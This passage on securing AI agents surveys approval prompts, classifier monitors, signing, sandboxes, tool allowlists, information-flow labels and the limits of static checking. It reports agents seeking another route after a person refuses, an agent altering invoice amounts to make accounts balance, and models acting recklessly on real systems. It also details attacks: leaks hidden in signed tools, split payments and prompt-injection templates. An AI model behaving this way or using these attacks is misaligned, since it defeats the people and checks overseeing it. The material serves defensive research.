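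*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that agents look for another route when a person denies a request, so a refusal may not stop the agent from sharing the invoices. The employee may have objected to sharing them at all, while the agent treats the refusal as an objection to one command.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, judges actions in place of the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. The classifier checks the contents of a generated script before allowing it to run, and auto mode ignores broad rules such as `python:*`. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This makes it harder for the agent to persuade the classifier to approve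 a bad action, and the text in the supplier's cell never reaches the classifier directly. In our example, the classifier would have a good chance of detecting that nobody asked for the extra upload.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, and people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, missing 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

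This is a large improvement over a tired user, but Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The classifier's approval is also a prediction about one action, so it lacks the certainty of a matching hash.

### Signing the code automatically

The client could sign summary.py with its own key as soon as the model finishes writing it. The signature would prove that this client produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. If malware on the employee's computer altered the script before it ran, the client would detect the change. After an incident, investigators could use the signatures to tell the agent's files from the employee's.

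Automatic signing barely reduces usefulness because every script still runs, but it doesn't stop harmful scripts because the client signs those too. It can make things worse if the company's allowlist treats the client's key like a trusted publisher's, since any prompt injection that influences the code would then produce approved software. The client should use a separate key for generated code, and the allowlist should give that key no more trust than an ad hoc signature.

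The company that runs the model can also sign what the model produces. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates how ready 20 methods of governing AI systems in use are, based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. One method is signing tool calls. In simplified form, the platform would compute

*s* = Sign(*skₚ*, *H*(model, tool, inputs))

where *skₚ* is the platform's private key. A valid signature would show which platform issued the call and that nobody had altered it. It would not show that the call was wise, or that the user wanted it. If the supplier's cell led the model to request the upload, the platform really did issue that request, so the signature would be valid.

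The signature also covers only what is in the call. If the call is `python summary.py`, the signature covers the file's name but not the 40 lines inside the file, unless the platform includes the script's text or hash in the call.

Ansari found that two of the four companies have part of this in production. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning so that its service can recognize it when a client sends it back. Google does the same and also attaches signatures to tool calls. A follow-up request to its Gemini 3 Pro model fails if a required signature is missing. These signatures let a platform check its own earlier output. Ansari distinguishes them from a stronger form, not yet deployed, that an outsider such as the employer could verify.

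A more ambitious method would give every output a certificate that ties it to the input, the exact model and the secure hardware the model ran on, though the certificate would still describe only where the script came from. None of the four companies offers such certificates, and Ansari puts them in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years of research.

### Running it in a sandbox

A sandbox limits the damage without anyone having to judge whether the code is safe. The client could give summary.py a read-only copy of invoices.xlsx and a connection to the chat service, and nothing else. The harmless script would work as before, but the harmful version's upload would fail because the sandbox blocks the supplier's address.

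This protection depends on how well the limits fit the task. The extra line could post the entire spreadsheet in the chat channel instead, because the sandbox allows that connection. If the chat service hosts other companies at the same address, the line might send the file to the supplier's own workspace on that service. Removing network access would stop both, but the script could then only calculate the summary, not post it.

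Somebody also has to set these limits for each new task. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because every new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network access weakens the isolation. A company that sets broad limits to save effort gives up much of the protection.

The technology for sandboxing agents is widely available. Ansari found that all four companies support or document sandboxes for agents, but only OpenAI provides a complete one on its own platform. The others leave much of the work to customers. Ansari also rated each method against 12 types of adversary, from an ordinary user to a state that runs the system itself, and judged sandboxing adequate against two and partly effective against five. These ratings are judgments based on documents and research, not results of attacks.

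### Letting it call only approved tools

The client can instead keep the script from opening files or network connections by itself, and give it two approved functions:

- `read_sheet`, which opens only the spreadsheet that the employee named;
- `post_message`, which posts up to 500 characters in the finance channel.

The model still writes the code that adds up the totals, but every effect outside the script goes through a tool that somebody has reviewed. The signed allowlist therefore applies again, because both tools have publishers, hashes and pins. The upload to the supplier fails because neither function can perform it, and the length limit stops the script from posting the whole spreadsheet in one message.

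The policy needs a sandbox underneath it. Without one, the script could bypass the two functions and reach the network with Python's own commands.

It also requires more preparation than the other policies. A developer has to build each function and a reviewer has to approve it, and the agent can do only what someone anticipated. If the employee next asks for a chart, the agent may have to wait for a new tool. The policy therefore suits an office agent with predictable tasks better than a coding agent.

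Ansari found that all four companies offer a way to define which tools a model may call and what inputs each accepts. Such rules were adequate against two of the 12 types of adversary and partly effective against four. A rule can also miss an attack that spreads the harm over many calls. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that splits one payment into small pieces. The attack succeeded every time when the policy had no limit on the total, and never when it had one. Our harmful script could post the spreadsheet 500 characters at a time, so `post_message` also needs a limit on the number of messages.

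A company can combine these policies. It could run summary.py in a sandbox with no network access, give it the two approved functions, and have the client sign the script for the record. It could then prompt the employee only once, just before `post_message` sends anything. The prompt would show the finished message and the channel name, which an employee can check in a few seconds without knowing Python.

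## What a valid signature does not say about behavior

The checks described so far establish a tool's provenance, meaning who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. Where data goes depends on the tool's code, the text the model reads and the choices the model makes. A company's salary sheet can end up on a stranger's server even if every tool involved has a valid signature and matches its pin. An approved tool might copy the sheet in secret, the agent might follow an instruction in an email to send it, or the agent might decide by itself that sharing the sheet is the quickest way to finish a task.

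### A signed tool with hidden code

A publisher may sign malicious code knowingly or unknowingly. In 2024, two releases of XZ, a widely used data compression tool, turned out to contain a backdoor even though a project maintainer had signed them.

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built signed tools with hidden code to see which defenses would stop them. Their main example is a local MCP server that extracts text from PDF documents. It may send documents to one outside text-recognition service, which the company has cleared to see finance documents but not personnel records. The attack takes two calls:

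1. The agent asks the tool to read a salary sheet. The tool returns the correct text and keeps a copy of the sheet in memory.
2. Later in the session, the agent asks the same tool to read an invoice. The tool sends the invoice to the text-recognition service, as it is allowed to, and adds the salary sheet to the request.

The copy remains between the calls because clients usually start a local server once and leave it running for the whole session. The agent gets the right answer both times, so the results give no sign of a problem. The signature is valid because it covers the hidden lines along with the rest of the code.

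Aun and colleagues tested this tool against MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source defense that Meta released in May 2026. MCPGuard works partly inside the operating system's kernel and limits the files a server can open, the programs it can run and the network hosts it can contact. The test session had six calls, including summaries of personnel and board documents, an invoice for the text-recognition service and a post on a public blog. The researchers planted unique strings in the protected documents and recorded whether any reached a host not cleared for them. They ran each tool three times under each of MCPGuard's seven configurations.

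| What the tool does | Leaks in the three configurations without kernel enforcement | Leaks in the four configurations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends data straight to an unlisted host | Every trial | None |
| Keeps data from earlier calls and adds it to a permitted request | Every trial | Every trial |
| Adds files it may read, but doesn't need, to a permitted request | Every trial | Every trial |
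| Only its advertised job | None | None |

MCPGuard worked as designed. It controls where a program can connect, and Meta does not claim that it controls which documents are sent over a permitted connection. A single leak shows that the attack is possible, so three trials are enough here, though they would be too few to estimate a rate.

The researchers then used a language model to write many more versions of the attack, this time hidden in a tool that reads notes. After discarding the failures, they had 91 tools that did their advertised job and leaked data when nothing stopped them. An allowlist of destinations, the kind of control that MCPGuard applies, stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's host but none of the 20 that used a permitted host. The overall block rate of 78% depends on how many tools of each type the researchers generated, and an attacker who knew about the allowlist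 would always choose a permitted host.

A reviewer might not have caught these tools either. The team had also written 52 malicious releases by hand. A code scan flagged only one of them after the researchers disguised the code, and a short trial with decoy data flagged 28.

### Limiting what the tool can see

Aun and colleagues propose a defense, called germline execution, that doesn't require anyone to recognize the hidden code. The name comes from the biological idea that what happens to a body does not alter the cells that produce the next generation. The client loads the tool into a clean process that never receives any user data. For each call, it makes a disposable copy of that process, gives the copy only the documents that the call's destination may see, and destroys it afterward. The copy that handles the invoice therefore never receives the salary sheet.

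Some calls need more than one copy. Suppose the agent asks the tool to annotate the invoice and supplies the salary sheet for reference. The agent may see both documents, but the text-recognition service may see only the invoice. Write *ℓ*(*x*) for the set of labels on document *x*, such as "finance" or "personnel", and *c*(*d*) for the labels that destination *d* is cleared to receive. The documents that *d* may see are

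*V*(*d*) = {*x* : *ℓ*(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*)}

*V* contains only the invoice for the service but both documents for the agent, so the client makes two copies. The first has the invoice, and only its requests reach the service. The second has both documents and produces the agent's answer. If the second copy also tries to contact the service, a trusted program called the broker compares its request with the first copy's. If they match, the broker passes on the service's earlier reply. Otherwise, it sends nothing and records the difference.

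The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, nothing a destination receives can depend on the contents of a document outside *V*(*d*), whatever the tool's code does. They also tested 51 attack cases three times each.

| Defense | Runs with a detected leak (of 153) |
|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, plus labels on each reply | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, plus limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
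| The same, plus a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy per call | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

The 5.9% figure is for a cut-down version of the researchers' own method, so the leak rates for the competing defenses range from 9.8% to 74.5% of runs. In six of the 114 runs in the top row, the agent passed on the data and the tool did nothing wrong.

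The zero is less impressive than 153 runs suggest. Every count in the table is a multiple of three, apparently because repeating a case always gave the same result, so the evidence is closer to 51 tests. The same team wrote the attacks and the defense, and the test covered one imaginary user's files. It could also count only leaks that its detector recognized. The proof is therefore more important than the count, and it rests on these assumptions:

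- The operating system, the broker, the signature check and the company's labels are all correct. If somebody labels the salary sheet "public", it gets no protection.
- Each copy can communicate only through the broker.
- The clean process has never held user data. The broker checks for open channels and shared memory before making each copy.
- File names and the tool's other inputs are public. A password typed into one of those inputs would reach every copy.
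- A reply from an outside service may contain anything the service was ever cleared to receive, and the broker labels it accordingly.

A sixth assumption is that the client controls the clock and the random numbers the tool uses. This assumption matters only for proving afterward that a tool misbehaved.

The method addresses only leaks, so it would not stop a tool from sending a harmful command that contains no secret, such as an order to delete a file. The proof also does not cover signals that a tool could send through the timing of its requests. The client can't copy a program that runs on a remote server, so it can only assume the worst about the server's replies. In a test, this blocked some legitimate posts.

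The overhead seems acceptable. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97. Four ordinary MCP servers gave their usual output in 780 calls, except for the time shown by a clock tool. But a tool that keeps notes in its own memory would lose them after each call unless its developer changed it to store them through the broker.

A company with this protection would still have good reasons to keep its signed allowlist. The list keeps out publishers that nobody has vetted, and a pin holds back a malicious update until somebody approves it. If hidden code is discovered, the signature connects it to a publisher's key, and the hash identifies the release to revoke. Germline execution can strengthen the case for revocation, because the broker saves a record of about seven kilobytes when two copies send different requests. With that record, the documents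 and the signed release, somebody else can rerun the tool and confirm that it tried to pass on data the destination wasn't allowed to see. A call that needs only one copy produces no such record, because there is nothing to compare.

### An honest tool and an injected instruction

Data can also leak through a tool with no malicious code if a prompt injection misleads the agent. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) attributes this weakness to agents reading the user's request and the contents of an email as text in the same channel, with no structural separation between them.

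In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a public competition to measure how often indirect prompt injection works. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of the time. In each scenario, the participant controlled one email, file, web page or similar item that the agent would read during an ordinary task. In one, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and the participant had to write a fake marketing email that made the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no hint of what had happened.

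Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was higher for agents that called tools (4.8%) than for agents that wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. A low rate per attempt gives limited protection because an attacker can keep trying. Participants eventually succeeded against even Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. One attack template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

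Attacking was easier in the competition than usual. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn.

Some newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark built from attacks in these competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. But people had already written these attacks for other models. Anthropic also used an automated attacker that had practiced on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models. In coding tasks, it succeeded in 9.3% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and, with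 200 attempts at each scenario, succeeded at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. Filters that look for injected instructions reduced these figures to 2.1% of attempts and 18 scenarios.

Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored one set of runs in two ways. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time if any use of the targeted tool counted as success, but only 1.2% if the agent also had to give the tool the inputs the attacker wanted.

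A signed allowlist can limit what an injected instruction achieves. If the agent in the email scenario had been able to read mail but not change it, it could not have marked the deadline message as read, but it could still have left the message out of the summary. The combination of tools also matters, as it did for the agent that could read payroll files and then gained a web browser. Acharya and Gupta cite a study of 177,436 tools in which the share that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A company that approves tools without much thought is therefore increasingly likely to give its agents tools that an attacker can use.

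Attribution and revocation help less here. The signature on the mail tool identifies a publisher who did nothing wrong, but it lets investigators rule out tampering and start looking at what the agent had read. Revoking the mail tool would stop the attack, but everyone would lose a working tool, and the same email might work against an agent using its replacement.

### Labels that follow the data

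Information-flow control deals with injected instructions more directly. The software around the model labels each piece of data and checks the labels before sending the data anywhere. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply this idea to agents.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two properties that labels usually record. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or secret. If the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label for each property:

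trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

The symbol ⊔ stands for combining labels. A summary of a public report and a secret one is therefore secret.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, which records where each value came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL also divides the agent's work between two language models. Suppose an employee tells an agent to find the bank account number in the latest email from a supplier, Brightwell, and send it to Dana in accounts.

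1. A planning model reads the employee's request, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the account number and sends the number to Dana.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and permitted readers.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the email and returns the account number. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the number with labels derived from the email.
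5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the inputs and their labels to a policy, which allows or denies the call.

Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The planning model never receives the instruction, and the quarantined model can't forward anything, so the plan continues as written. But the instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number instead of Brightwell's. The number would go to the right person, accurately labeled "untrusted", and Dana might pay the attacker. A policy could stop an agent from making a payment based on an untrusted number, but it can't supply the correct one.

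Without labels, keeping the models apart does not stop private data from leaking. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs for an agent that answers an email and has access to private notes. Without labels, an injected instruction can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply, which the plan then sends. With CaMeL's labels, the interpreter treats the reply as private and never sends it, however the quarantined model behaves. The proofs also show that refusals can reveal something about the notes if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe.

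FIDES also tracks labels as the agent works, and it hides selected information from the planning model so that untrusted text does not influence the plan. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES completed a wide range of tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection, with a modest loss of usefulness. *A2M* (2026) tested a defense based on FIDES, using one language model, GLM-4.6. The agent still called the attacker's tools more than 80% of the time, but the labels limited the damage, and three types of attack achieved their goal in only 11% to 23% of cases.

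Strict policies can make an agent less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. Turning them on stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL's planning model also has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that ordinary tool descriptions don't give the output's format, so somebody had to add it. A company that already reviews tool definitions for an allowlist could add the format during that review.

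Labels cannot stop some attacks. If an employee asks an agent to pay a bill as the attached document directs, anyone who controls the document can control the payment. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from what it defends against. Labels can also be wrong if a tool is malicious. CaMeL labels a reply according to the tool and the inputs of the current call, and keeps no record of what the tool received in earlier calls. Aun and colleagues tested CaMeL's published code with a tool that kept a private email from one call and returned it in the next. CaMeL labeled the reply public, and its policy allowed the agent to send it to an outsider. The attack works only if the company has declared that the tool has no side effects, which CaMeL does not check. Vetting tools for a signed allowlist therefore also makes the labels more reliable.

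### A harmful choice with approved tools

Suppose a manager tells an agent to make the month's accounts balance by five o'clock. Two invoices don't match the bank's records, so the agent uses an approved tool for correcting entries to change both amounts until the totals agree. Every check on signatures, pins and labels would pass, because the tool has no hidden code, nobody injected an instruction and no data left the company.

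In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four much more serious incidents, in which its models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to complete the task. Since this conclusion places the fault in the models' reasoning, signatures on their tools would probably have made no difference.

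An allowlist can keep the harmful option away from the agent. An agent that could only read the accounts would have had to report the mismatch. The company could also approve a correction tool that accepts changes only up to a small amount, or one that saves a proposed change for a person to confirm. These restrictions work whether the agent is careless, mistaken or under an attacker's influence. They lose most of their value if the list also includes a command shell or another general-purpose tool, because the agent can then use that tool to make the same change.

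The company could see from the client's call log that the agent changed the entries, and the pin would help rule out a fault in the tool. The company has no bad release to revoke, but it can take the correction tool away from this agent while it investigates. It can also switch to another model, though the new model may do the same thing.

### Signed model weights

A company might also want to sign the model. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds to text, are stored in files that a publisher can sign like any others. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA uses the OMS format, which it later adopted for skills, so a single signature covers the weights, the settings and the files that convert text into a form the model can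 process.

Customers who check the signature before loading a model know that the weights are the ones NVIDIA published, not a version an attacker trained to leak data. They can also pin the version that passed their own tests. But the signature identifies the publisher, who may not have trained the model. For example, NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is also valid if somebody trained a harmful habit into the model before NVIDIA signed it.

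The weights are only one of the things that determine what a model does. Write *θ* for the weights, *x* for everything the model reads and *y* for its response. The model defines a probability for each possible response, and the client usually picks one at random according to those probabilities:

*y* ~ *P*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y* | *x*)

A signature fixes the model's weights *θ*, but the input text *x* changes with every request and may include an attacker's email. The output *y* can vary even when *x* stays the same. The agent that altered two invoices might have reported the problem instead if the manager had worded the request differently, or if the same request had run a second time.

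A model's behavior also depends on the software around it. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has additional safeguards that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity. A signature on the weights could not tell the two apart. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests, those safeguards also sent about half of Fable's coding runs to an older model. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so they have no files to check and have to trust the operator, as they do with a remote MCP server.

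### Why no checker can settle the question

Nobody can build a program that reads any tool's code and always determines correctly whether the tool will ever leak the salary sheet. This follows from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

Suppose somebody had built such a checker, called Leaks. It reads any program *P* and always answers correctly whether *P* would ever upload the sheet. Now take any other program *Q* and write a new program *P* with two steps:

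1. Run *Q* without access to files or the network.
2. When *Q* finishes, upload the salary sheet.

*P* uploads the sheet only if *Q* finishes, so

Leaks(*P*) = yes exactly when *Q* finishes

Leaks could therefore determine, for every *Q*, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so Leaks cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, but not to properties of the program's text. A computer can easily determine whether a file contains a particular line or has a particular hash, so signature checks give definite answers.

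The theorem rules out a checker that is correct about every program, but not one that is correct about most programs or that sometimes answers "unsure". It assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> states, far too many to examine.

Rice's theorem does not directly apply to a language model producing one piece of text, because that takes a fixed amount of calculation and always finishes. But if a model recognizes 100,000 different words and word fragments, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs that are 1,000 words or fragments long, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. The checker would also need a definition of harm. An agent that changes the amount on an invoice could be correcting an error or committing fraud, depending on whether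 the original amount was right, and its action looks the same either way. If an agent can write and run programs, Rice's theorem applies to those programs as well.

Narrower properties are easier to guarantee because a computer can enforce them without predicting what a program will do. In a sandbox with no network access, the upload fails if *P* reaches its second step, so nobody has to work out whether *Q* will finish. Germline execution similarly ensures that a copy of a tool has nothing to leak.

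Another approach is to refuse anything that might be unsafe, even if this sometimes blocks safe things. CaMeL does this when it treats every answer based on a private document as private, even if the answer is only "yes" or "no". Its planning model must also write plans in a restricted form of Python, which are easier to control than arbitrary programs.

A company can also check a simplified description of its system. Acharya and Gupta describe an agent system as a finite set of agents, servers and tools that moves from one state to another. They define four properties for it, including one that keeps data within its permitted boundaries and one that limits each agent's privileges, and present results on when a computer can verify them. Such a check can find a dangerous combination of tools before anybody uses it. However, it relies on the description being accurate and complete, so it can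 miss what a tool's hidden code does.

Somebody still has to choose which property to enforce. A client could reliably enforce a rule that no salary data may leave the company, but that rule would also stop the company from paying its staff through an outside payroll service. If somebody added an exception for the service, a dishonest tool with access to the service could send it data that the exception was not meant to cover.
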